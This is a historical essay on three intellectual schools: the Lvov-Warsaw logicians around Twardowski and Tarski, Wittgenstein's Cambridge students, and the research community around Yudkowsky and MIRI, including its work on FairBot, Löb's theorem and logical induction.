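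Ajdukiewicz argued in the early 1930s that the rules for accepting sentences in a language fix what its words mean, and that no experience can force anyone to accept a sentence, because one can always change the language. Tarski found a problem with the first claim. Suppose the only rules for the names A and B require speakers to accept "A is not B" and "B is not A". Swapping the names leaves the rules unchanged, so the theory implies that A and B mean the same, although they must name different things. Ajdukiewicz gave up his theory in the mid-1930s, partly because of Tarski's work.

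Tarski, who belonged to the next generation, studied philosophy under Łukasiewicz, Leśniewski and Kotarbiński, according to *Logic of language and philosophy of language in 20th-century Poland* (1998). His most famous work, published in 1933, is a definition of truth. He required that it yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The obstacle is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it is not. Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language. The first language has no word for its own truth, so that sentence cannot be formed in it. He also proved that no consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can define its own truth. Such a system can refer to its own sentences by numbering them, so a definition would bring the contradiction back.

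Twardowski had defended the view that truth is not relative to a person or a time, so Tarski's work on truth would have dealt with a familiar subject in Lwów. Tarski's methods came from Warsaw, where the mathematicians behind the Polish school of topology had given Łukasiewicz and Leśniewski chairs in their own faculty. No other country tried this, and it gave the two philosophers students who were much better at mathematics than they were.

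### "Symbolomania"

Twardowski had doubts about this symbolism. In a 1921 essay, later translated as *Symbolomania and pragmatophobia* (Twardowski, 1979), he granted that some disciplines could not have made any progress without symbols. But he argued that people who calculate with symbols stop thinking about what the symbols stand for, and that the result is worth nothing until they translate it back into concepts and objects. He invented the two words, which mean a mania for symbols and a fear of things, to describe people who neglect this translation.

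Some readers took the essay as a veiled attack on symbolic logic. Jadacki (2021), in *Wkład Twardowskiego w rozwój logiki w Polsce*, rejects that reading but says that Twardowski saw the symptoms in some of his own students. He bases his account on an unfinished manuscript that Twardowski wrote by 1917. In it Twardowski asked that a logical system not force every judgment into a few fixed forms, that its rules need no special practice, and that it match the way people draw conclusions. He applied the same standards to Brentano, whose logic turned "Every man is mortal" into "There are men, and there are no immortal men". Twardowski objected that this made a simple affirmative statement into a compound one with a negative part.

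These demands suit a theory of everyday argument, but they would have ruled out much of what the Warsaw logicians did well, including Leśniewski's systems, which nobody can use without special practice. Twardowski himself tried to list the basic forms of inference and stopped after two.

But Twardowski did not try to stop his students. From October 1919 until at least the following July he attended a seminar on Russell's writings, usually weekly, with Ajdukiewicz and Łukasiewicz among the other members. By 1921 he had little power over chairs in Warsaw, so by holding back there he gave up less than he would have in Lwów. He had also changed his own mind about logic. He had at first treated psychology as its basis, but by 1908–09 he called that position untenable, partly because his student Łukasiewicz strongly opposed it. Jadacki (2017), in *The Lvov-Warsaw School from a Bird's Eye View*,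 adds that the Warsaw logicians paid attention to the intuitive meaning of their formulas to avoid the faults Twardowski had named.

### Who belonged

The phrase "Lvov School" appeared in print by 1913. More than 20 of Twardowski's doctoral students later became professors, according to *Jakiej kultury Polacy potrzebują?*. Łukasiewicz, Leśniewski, Kotarbiński and the psychologist Władysław Witwicki held chairs in Warsaw, Czeżowski taught in Wilno, and Zygmunt Zawirski taught in Poznań and then Kraków. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts about 80 active scholars in 1939, some of them in psychology, linguistics and the history of art. Brożek and colleagues count more than 150 members over the first two generations, because they include Twardowski, his students and their students.

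People counted as members by descent from Twardowski may not have had enough in common to be a school. Leśniewski and Kotarbiński rejected abstract objects, while Łukasiewicz accepted them. Kotarbiński was a materialist, while Jan Salamucha and Józef Bocheński were Catholic priests. Jadacki lists many shared beliefs, such as realism about knowledge and the view that truth is absolute, but says that members treated them as hypotheses they could drop. Izydora Dąmbska, one of Twardowski's later students, wrote in 1948 that method and a common language united the group. Ajdukiewicz considered it a school of rigorous thinking rather than a philosophical school. He also thought that G. E. Moore, Russell and their followers in England were doing the same thing. They were not Twardowski's pupils, so the method alone cannot define the group.

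The objection is strong against any claim that the whole group pursued a single programme. By Geison's definition, the Warsaw logicians were a research school and the wider group was something looser. But the group's shared training still gave its members a common standard of argument, which Enriques and Severi lacked. Tarski could refute Ajdukiewicz with a small example because Ajdukiewicz had stated his theory precisely enough to be refuted, and both accepted that the example counted.

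### War and after

Twardowski died in February 1938 and Leśniewski in May 1939. That September, Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the Soviet authorities closed the university in Lwów and replaced it with an ideological substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names six members of the school who died in the war, most of them Jews whom the Nazis murdered. They include the logicians Adolf Lindenbaum and Mordechaj Wajsberg, and Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum, who had worked out an axiomatic theory of induction. Eight more members emigrated during the war or soon afterwards. Łukasiewicz went to Dublin and Tarski to Berkeley.

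Dąmbska organised secret teaching in occupied Lwów, and by July 1941 she had 20 groups of four to six pupils. She qualified to lecture at a university in 1946. From 1949 the Communist authorities campaigned against "bourgeois" philosophy, and they removed her from university teaching in the 1950s and again in the 1960s. She held private seminars until she died. Ajdukiewicz worked for ten years in Poznań and then in Warsaw. Conditions eased after 1956, but the group never regained its earlier organisation.

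The school would probably have lasted longer without the war. Ajdukiewicz, who had married Twardowski's youngest daughter, held a chair in Lwów by 1928, two years before Twardowski retired, and Brożek and colleagues call the prospects there excellent. Other cities had their own professors and students, so the school no longer depended on one seminar.

The school might still have broken up, but more slowly. Many of the younger Warsaw logicians were mathematicians who had never written summaries for Twardowski, and Kotarbiński had proposed in the early 1920s that people stop using the word "philosophy". Jadacki calls the supposed split between Lwów and Warsaw a myth, since the Warsaw logicians objected to vague philosophy rather than to philosophy itself. Jadacki may be right about their attitudes, but their problems were still becoming more technical.

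Logicians abroad built on the Warsaw results, so this part of the school's work was already becoming part of international logic. The rest of the school's philosophy had much less influence abroad, even when its members published in English, French or German. In Poland, individual teachers continued the school's training, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives that training much of the credit for keeping Polish philosophy academically sound until 1989.

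## Wittgenstein's classes in Cambridge and his followers

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) taught philosophy at Cambridge from January 1930 until the summer of 1947, with two breaks of about a year and a half each. He was already famous for the *Tractatus*, a short 1921 book about how sentences picture facts, but he had come to think it was seriously mistaken. He published almost nothing after it, so people learned his new philosophy mainly from his classes. His students mostly watched him think, unlike Twardowski's students, who had been given strict rules for written papers.

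### Thinking aloud

*The Wittgenstein Lectures, Revisited* (Klagge, 2019) reconstructs Wittgenstein's classes term by term from letters, diaries and students' notes. Most lasted two hours and met in his sparsely furnished rooms at the top of a staircase in Trinity College. People who came early got a deck chair and the others sat on the floor. In his 1961 talk *Wittgenstein's Influence*, Gasking remembered groups of 12 to 20. A. C. Jackson counted 31 people at the first class of 1947, in a room that comfortably held 12, and 10 at the last.

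Wittgenstein was glad when people dropped out of his classes, and he turned away visitors who did not plan to stay for the whole term. He told Wasfi Hijab, a student in his last two years of teaching, that he was like a piano teacher. He said he was teaching a technique, and that anyone who heard only a little of it would think it was noise.

Wittgenstein rarely brought notes. Norman Malcolm, an American who joined the classes in 1939, wrote in a memoir excerpted by Philosophy Now that it was hardly correct to call them lectures, because Wittgenstein was doing original research in front of the class. He asked people questions and reacted to their answers. When he was struggling with a thought, he stopped all questions with a movement of his hand. Hijab estimated that a two-hour class included fifteen to twenty minutes of silence. When Wittgenstein got stuck, he walked about muttering that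 he was a fool.

Gelfand often feigned ignorance, but Wittgenstein admitted in his diary in 1936 that he had often pretended to understand something when he was only hoping it would become clear. During the war, the logician Georg Kreisel went for walks with him on Fridays, and Wittgenstein would sketch the next day's class in a few minutes. Kreisel thought these sketches expressed Wittgenstein's ideas much better than the classes did.

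Rush Rhees, who later became one of Wittgenstein's closest friends, attended a few classes in 1933 and decided to stop. In a letter translated in *Wittgenstein and His Literary Executors* (Erbacher, 2016), he complained that Wittgenstein never explained an unclear point in simple words but looked for another simile. He wondered whether some of the audience had learned anything except that philosophy was "tremendously difficult". Rhees went back, but he had identified a real risk, since a student who did not understand could easily mistake the difficulty for depth.

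### What games have in common

One of Wittgenstein's best-known examples shows what he was trying to teach. Philosophers since Socrates had asked what all the things we call by one name have in common, so he asked what all games have in common. Not all games involve competition, because people play patience alone. Not all involve winning and losing, because a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does neither. Chess and tennis need different kinds of skill, and some dice games need none. Wittgenstein called the similarities among games "family resemblance", because members of a family also resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Some have the same nose, and others the same walk. People use the word "game" well without a definition, so he concluded that it had been a mistake to insist on one.

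He also invented "language-games", which are simple practices that show how words are used. In one of them, a builder shouts "Slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. Anyone watching would see that the word does more than name an object. Students could immediately apply both ideas to words such as "knowledge" or "meaning".

The mathematician Reuben Goodstein remembered another example from a class in 1931. Wittgenstein asked the class to imagine a rope that ran out of the window and across the court, and asked whether it made sense to call it infinitely long. Measuring it foot by foot could never show that it was. But a machine at one end might show the length by turning a pointer through an angle whose tangent is proportional to the length. The tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches ninety degrees, so if the pointer turned through exactly ninety degrees, we might well call the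 rope infinitely long. Whether a rope can "really" be infinite then looks like a less deep question, because the answer depends on what one counts as measuring it.

In November 1931 Wittgenstein wrote that a philosophy teacher gives a pupil foods "not because they are to his taste, but in order to change his ...". His own students learned to distrust theories and to look for the misunderstanding behind a problem. Elizabeth Anscombe came to the classes in the 1940s feeling trapped by the theory that we perceive only our own sensations. She said in class that she still wanted to say "Blue is there". The older students laughed, but Wittgenstein took her seriously and asked her to imagine a word "painy" for a property of certain surfaces. Presumably such surfaces would hurt when touched, but nobody would think the pain was in them. Anscombe wrote that this treatment worked.

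Followers can turn a teacher's method into a doctrine. Wittgenstein used to recommend asking how one would verify a statement, as one of several ways to get clear about its use. He later complained that some people had made a dogma of this. He ended his 1939 lectures by saying, "The seed I’m most likely to sow is a certain jargon."

### The Blue Book

In the autumn of 1933 between 30 and 40 people came to one of Wittgenstein's classes, which upset him. After a few weeks he stopped lecturing and dictated notes to five students instead, to be copied for the rest. The notes were bound in blue paper and became known as the Blue Book. The following year he dictated the Brown Book to Alice Ambrose and Francis Skinner.

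Typescripts of both spread around the world, against his wishes. He told Bertrand Russell that they would be hard to understand because they only hinted at many points and he had meant them for people who had heard the lectures. He usually forbade other note-taking because he feared that somebody would publish his spontaneous remarks as his considered opinions. The worry was reasonable, but his caution left outsiders with no authorised text to criticise until 1953, and an insider could always answer that they had misunderstood.

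### Turing and the falling bridge

Alan Turing attended Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures on the foundations of mathematics and could argue with him on equal terms. Turing was 26 and had published his theory of computing machines more than two years earlier. We know what they said from the notes of four other students, which Cora Diamond later edited.

Wittgenstein thought that logicians had an almost superstitious fear of contradictions. He asked what harm came from "I am lying", a version of the sentence that Tarski had to keep out of his definition of truth. Turing replied that a contradiction is normally a sign of a mistake, and that a bridge might fall down if engineers relied on a calculation with a hidden contradiction.

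Standard logic makes the danger worse because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system proves both a statement p and "not p". Then "p or 2 × 2 = 369" follows from p, since an "or" statement is true if either part is. But "not p" rules out the first part, so 2 × 2 = 369.

Wittgenstein answered that people should simply not draw conclusions from a contradiction. Turing said that this would not be enough, because one could get round the rule without going through the contradiction. In the proof above, for example, no line states "p and not p", so an engineer could use p in one place and "not p" in another without noticing.

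Turing was right about standard logic. Logicians have since built systems that can contain a contradiction without proving everything, but they had to change the rules of inference, usually by giving up the last step of that proof. Wittgenstein's best reply was that nothing had yet gone wrong in this way, which is a fair point about bridges but doesn't answer Turing's argument.

Wittgenstein seems to have valued Turing's opposition. When Turing was going to miss a lecture, Wittgenstein told the class that the lecture would have to be a digression, because it was no good getting the others to agree to something Turing would not accept. The remark suggests that he saw Turing as an outside check on the class, and a stronger one than the rest of the audience.

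### Imitation and independence

Students picked up Wittgenstein's manner as well as his method. Erbacher writes that many of them copied his gestures and phrases on their way to his classes, which put Rhees off. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish student who later succeeded him as professor, thought it almost impossible to learn from him without imitating his expressions and tone of voice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* repeats a story from Cornell University, where Malcolm taught and Wittgenstein visited him. A graduate student who arrived late at a seminar saw Wittgenstein speaking and whispered, "Who is this guy trying to imitate Malcolm?"

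Wittgenstein detested academic life and often urged students to leave it for something useful, such as farm work. Skinner, a promising mathematician, became a factory mechanic. But the advice was good for Maurice Drury, who became a doctor and was glad he did.

Publishing could strain a student's relationship with Wittgenstein. In 1935 Ambrose published an article on finitism in mathematics, roughly the view that mathematics should deal only with what can be constructed or checked in finitely many steps. The historian David Loner calls it the first published exposition of Wittgenstein's later ideas, though it also drew on her own research. According to the usual story, Wittgenstein tried to stop the article and broke with her when she refused. Cambridge University Library's *‘It is a person’s privilege to go to hell’* uses their letters to show that the friendship ended more gradually and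 more painfully. Ambrose went on to a long career at Smith College in Massachusetts.

Wittgenstein doubted his own teaching. In 1940 he wrote that a teacher may raise pupils to a height that is not natural to them, so that they sink back as soon as he leaves the room, and that perhaps this was true of him. In *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, published in the London Review of Books, Malcolm reports that the literary critic F. R. Leavis did not think Wittgenstein was a good university teacher, though Leavis had met only some of the students and never attended a class.

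The best students' later work is evidence against this. In 1951 von Wright founded modern deontic logic, the logic of obligation. He noticed that "obligatory" is related to "permitted" as "necessary" is to "possible", so an act is obligatory exactly when leaving it undone is not permitted. Goodstein proved a theorem about whole numbers in 1944, and logicians showed in 1982 that it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

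According to Erbacher, Wittgenstein counted Anscombe among his ten best students. Her *Intention* (1957) is still a starting point for the philosophy of action. In one example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the detective can correct the mistake by changing his list. If the shopper's own list says "butter", he cannot correct his mistake by crossing the word out, because the mistake is in what he did. An intention, like the shopping list, sets a standard for the action and does not merely describe it.

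Several of the more independent students had trained elsewhere first, von Wright in Helsinki and Anscombe at Oxford. Rhees had already taught philosophy for four years in Manchester, and he kept defending Franz Brentano's views against Wittgenstein's. Their earlier training may have protected them from simply copying Wittgenstein, though he may also have liked people who were already hard to influence.

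### Editing the papers

In January 1951, three months before he died, Wittgenstein left his unpublished writings to Rhees, Anscombe and von Wright. In his will, he told them to publish as much as they thought fit (quoted in Kenny 2006). Rhees knew something about such work because he had spent a year in Innsbruck with Alfred Kastil, who was editing Brentano's manuscripts.

The *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein's main later work, came out in 1953 with Anscombe's English translation. More books followed every few years until the early 1980s. Kenny praises the heirs for promptly publishing serviceable editions. The manuscripts left them with many decisions, however, and Erbacher (2015), in *Editorial Approaches to Wittgenstein’s Nachlass*, finds that the three heirs developed different approaches, so their editions differ significantly. Anscombe and Rhees, for example, printed a late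 typescript on psychology as Part II of the *Investigations*. The 2009 editors decided that it was a separate work and retitled it.

The editing preserved the philosophy and brought it to far more people than the classes had. It also let followers spend decades working out what Wittgenstein had meant. This scholarship is worthwhile but easy to confuse with progress on the philosophical problems.

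### The high point and the decline

After the war, the centre of Wittgensteinian philosophy moved from Cambridge to Oxford. Gilbert Ryle, a friend of Wittgenstein's, oversaw an expansion there from 11 philosophers in 1939 to 43 in 1950 (Tripodi 2019, *Analytic Philosophy and the Later Wittgensteinian Tradition*). People who had known or studied under Wittgenstein wrote seven of the nine papers in the new school's first anthology. Some members of the school expected to finish off all of philosophy within fifty years.

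By the 1980s this confidence had gone. A count of citations in five leading analytic journals from 1985 to 2014 ranked Wittgenstein 63rd, with 199. David Lewis, an American who built ambitious metaphysical theories, came first with 2,119. Yet Wittgenstein's name appeared in a growing share of philosophical titles in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. Philosophers still wrote about him, but fewer in the analytic mainstream used his ideas in their own work.

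The historian Peter Hacker, himself a Wittgensteinian, attributes much of the change to the rise of American philosophy and the influence of W. V. Quine. Wittgenstein had separated questions about concepts, which belong to philosophy, from questions of fact, which belong to science. Quine denied any sharp line between the two, and many philosophers came to see their subject as continuous with science. Hacker regards this as more or less the end of analytic philosophy. Tripodi accepts much of the history but objects that Hacker does not separate what happened from whether it was a good thing. Tripodi thinks social and cultural forces mattered more than arguments.

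Bonino and Tripodi (2019), in *Academic Success in America*, tested part of this by tracing the careers of people who wrote American philosophy dissertations between 1981 and 2010. Of the 329 whose abstracts mentioned Wittgenstein, 35% never became professors of philosophy, compared with 17% of the 404 whose abstracts mentioned Lewis or one of three other prominent analytic philosophers. The Wittgenstein group also had less successful careers among graduates of top-ranked universities, and did worse than a random sample of dissertation writers. There was no such disadvantage from 1951 to 1980. Careers apparently worsened before the number of dissertations on Wittgenstein fell, so Bonino and Tripodi suggest that hiring committees led the decline. Tripodi (2020) adds that a shortage of posts turned a dispute about philosophy into a fight over jobs.

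The order of events is useful evidence, though the earlier figures rest on only 107 dissertations about Wittgenstein. It does not show why the committees lost interest, and arguments may have persuaded them. Wittgensteinians held, for example, that a person's reasons for acting are not causes. In 1963 Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. It is hard to say which reason was the real one without saying which one caused the action. This was a strong objection, and many philosophers accepted it.

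### Progress without theses

Wittgenstein gave his students no list of open problems and did not want them to defend his opinions. If philosophical problems are confusions, successful work removes one and leaves the next person nothing to build on. His followers can reply that clearer understanding is progress too. Kenny believed that some of Wittgenstein's insights about language and mind were irreversible advances, but by 1984, within one generation, he was lamenting that people had forgotten them, which is odd if the advances were irreversible.

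The school could also be corrected whenever its members made a definite claim. In 1939 Wittgenstein told his class that reports of dreams are more basic than the dreams themselves, and Malcolm developed the idea in a 1959 book. Physiologists had recently found that people woken during rapid eye movements usually report dreams. Malcolm argued that scientists who used eye movements to decide when someone was dreaming would be inventing a new concept of dreaming. Hilary Putnam replied in 1962 that scientists can find a better test for something without changing what the word means. Doctors often do this with diseases, and Putnam's view has held up better than Malcolm's.

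Wittgenstein's ideas have led to the clearest progress when someone turned them into claims that others could reject. Von Wright, Anscombe and Saul Kripke all did this, though Kripke never studied under him. In 1982 Kripke restated Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule as a puzzle about a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defined "quus" as a rule that gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's past sums fit both rules, so Kripke asked what fact about the person shows that they meant "plus" all along.

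Many Wittgenstein scholars think that Kripke misread him, but philosophers who cared little about Wittgenstein had to find an answer to Kripke's puzzle. Bonino and Tripodi found only 22 dissertations on Wittgenstein whose abstracts mentioned the puzzle, and 15 of them came from high-ranked universities.

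## Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. By 2024 MIRI was trying to persuade governments to stop anyone from building it. In the years between, readers of Yudkowsky's online essays formed a small school of mathematical research, and MIRI, now based in Berkeley, California, gave them problems, workshops and jobs. Their best-known results concern how programs can reason about one another and about themselves.

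### From essays to problems

Yudkowsky, who never went to university, at first assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, he decided this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now usually called alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog essays on probability, reasoning and AI, known as the Sequences, and the forum LessWrong grew around them.

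Two of Yudkowsky's ideas became research problems. One was that an agent normally wants to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI that could rewrite its code should likewise want the new version to share its goals, but it would need a reason to trust a version that might be smarter than itself. The other idea was timeless decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of every copy of its decision procedure. Two identical programs that reason this way will cooperate even when each could gain by cheating.

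Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its *2018 Update* that MIRI also used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste from anyone it hired, and that most people there shared a taste for getting the foundations right. Its researchers liked to ask what they still couldn't do if the problem were far easier, for example with unlimited computing power.

Some members had doctorates in mathematics, but they had to learn these problems through the forum, workshops, a summer fellowship and local discussion groups. By 2018 MIRI was also sending newcomers to a set of exercises on fixed points by Scott Garrabrant, one of its researchers. Yudkowsky helped edit Arbital's list *Researchers in value alignment theory*, which was last updated in 2016. It has only eleven names, most of them listed with a problem. Seven of the eleven worked at MIRI, and the only established professor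 of computer science was Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Earlier authors had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe from exploitation, but two versions that differ by a single character will defect against each other.

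FairBot, the first program Barasz and colleagues studied, searches for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. But when FairBot plays against itself, each copy needs a proof about the other, so one might expect the reasoning to be circular and both copies to defect.

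The two programs cooperate. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so C is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, "if C is provable, then C". By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever the axioms prove a sentence of this form, they also prove C.

Löb's theorem seems to draw its conclusion from too little, but its proof is short. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then C", which one can construct with Kurt Gödel's method of numbering sentences. Suppose L is provable. Then the axioms also prove that L is provable, and combining these two proofs gives a proof of C. By assumption, if C is provable, then C is true. So if L is provable, then C is true, which is what L states. This argument can be carried out from the axioms, so L is provable, and C follows. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI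 safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, calls the result about FairBot deeply surprising.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with the program that always cooperates.

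Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who later founded a research centre of his own, were among the paper's six authors. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved the main theorem in an unpublished draft. The paper grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and its authors thanked readers of LessWrong.

Löb's theorem also makes it harder for an agent to trust its successor. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same axioms. To trust the successor completely, the agent would have to prove, for every statement C, that if the successor proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. The same year, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggested avoiding part of the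 obstacle by letting the second agent think but not act. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski, reports that the solutions found so far work only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

### Prices for unproved statements

Mathematicians often have good evidence for a statement before anyone proves it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this kind of confidence. Let S be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If S is true, calculation can prove it, so it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of S as of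 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not calculated the digit should presumably give S a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. As a slow program lists more and more theorems, a reasoner sets new prices every day, and traders buy or sell at them. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

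This condition has many consequences. Prices must settle in the long run, because if the price of a share kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If a fast program produces an endless list of true statements, the reasoner must learn to price new ones close to $1, often long before anyone has proved them. Otherwise a trader could buy them cheaply and wait for the proofs. And if there is no fast way to predict late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

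Such prices do not obviously exist, since the traders see the prices before they trade. The solution requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price. Consider one trader and one statement. If the trader would still buy at $1, the reasoner sets the price at $1, where buyers cannot gain. If the trader would still sell at $0, the reasoner sets the price at $0, where sellers cannot gain. Otherwise the trader buys at $0 and sells at $1, so at some price in between the trader does nothing. A fixed point theorem extends this argument to many statements. To handle all the traders, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one large trading firm that limits how much each can lose.

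The continuity requirement also handles a relative of the liar sentence: "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would make money at every price. But a trader whose orders change continuously has to trade less and less near 50 cents, so the reasoner can safely let the price approach that value.

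Logical inductors also trust their own later prices, approximately and in the long run. If a logical inductor learns that it will later price a statement above 80 cents, it should price it at about 80 cents or more now. The exact theorem blurs the later price slightly, because of sentences like the one above. An agent that relied on proofs could not have this general trust in itself without contradiction, so using probabilities partly avoids the Löbian obstacle.

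The paper calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and does not choose actions. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

*Logical Induction* has five authors, and Yudkowsky is not one of them. In a shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) thanked him for comments, along with people from MIRI's summer fellowship and a discussion group in Los Angeles. They developed their own method to address his question of how an agent can trust its own reasoning. Yudkowsky's Sequences had treated Bayes' theorem as the model of good reasoning. Demski later moved the work further from Yudkowsky by using logical induction to argue that rational beliefs need not always change in the way the theorem requires.

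### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, based on ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. They wanted new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to training neural networks. In 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless somebody specifically decided to release them.

One reason MIRI kept its research private was that a better understanding of AI might also help people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares wrote that researchers held back from some ideas for fear of this, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took too much time. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James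 Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into equations. But the comparison weakens his argument, because Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, as Soares also wrote.

Soares also listed costs, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess new researchers, get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and give donors less to judge it by. He also said that he had solved the original version of the problem about trusting successors, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

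Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million that year on this and other work. Soares could not tell whether they had carried the programme out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not help find the cause because they had not seen the research. Severi, by contrast, had published his false limit on nodes, which allowed Beniamino Segre to refute it after only about a year.

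In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written in August 2024, Demski reported feeling somewhat burned out on highly secret work. The idea had always been that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but he was never sure what. He also thought that research was significantly slower without outside feedback, whereas Soares had predicted that privacy would speed it up. One researcher's impression doesn't settle whether privacy slowed the work, and a public version of the 2017 programme might have failed too. But Soares's own report of slow progress hardly supports his prediction.

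Some of the school's work stayed public throughout. The best-known example from 2020 is Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment can depend on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Most theories of agents fix that boundary in advance.

### The turn to policy

By 2023 Yudkowsky and Soares had little hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen to warnings about AI. MIRI put policy and public communication first, and in 2024 it said its objective was to get the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book on the subject for general readers in 2025.

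One staff member, Lisa, disagreed in a footnote to MIRI's January 2024 announcement. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical evidence more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. MIRI called the split "parting ways", while Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

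A surprised reader commented on MIRI's newsletter (MIRI 2024) to ask why MIRI would not at least host research on the problems it thought people had to solve, since a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. This is a strong objection, though an organisation changing direction may reasonably not want to manage a research group it no longer believes in. MIRI was not obviously short of money, since it expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 (MIRI 2024).

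By this time the researchers had moved well beyond Yudkowsky's ideas, but their salaries still depended on his confidence in the work. By contrast, Moore's best students had been running their own departments for decades when he retired. A month after leaving, Demski had no grant and was asking readers for donations. The school no longer had an institution, but its vocabulary survived in the names suggested for the levels of support, which included "Paperclip minimizer", "Logical inductor" and "Bayesian tyrant".

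### Deference and isolation

In another comment on the 2024 strategy update, a reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The reader admired the Sequences but thought they were wrong about some basic concepts. If the reader is right, the school's lack of progress is only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Similarly, decades of failure by physicists who believed in the ether did not show that physics was stuck.

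The technical record gives some reason to doubt that members simply deferred to Yudkowsky. Garrabrant and Demski disagreed with him, or at least developed their own views, on probability and on what an agent is. The charge of deference is more plausible for the choice of problems, because people who came to MIRI through the Sequences had learned from Yudkowsky which questions mattered, and MIRI then selected them for similar taste.

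Critics also complained that MIRI was cut off from ordinary academic review. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, written for donors, described MIRI's mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce, which can be a reason to fund it. Soares said that no AI journal or conference wanted papers mainly reporting that their authors had become less confused. That may be true of AI, but logicians were willing to publish the theorems. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists the paper on FairBot as appearing at an AI conference workshop in 2014, and Andrew Critch's version for programs with limited resources as appearing in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Nobody outside MIRI could review its private work. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a plain list of what it had produced and what each project had cost.

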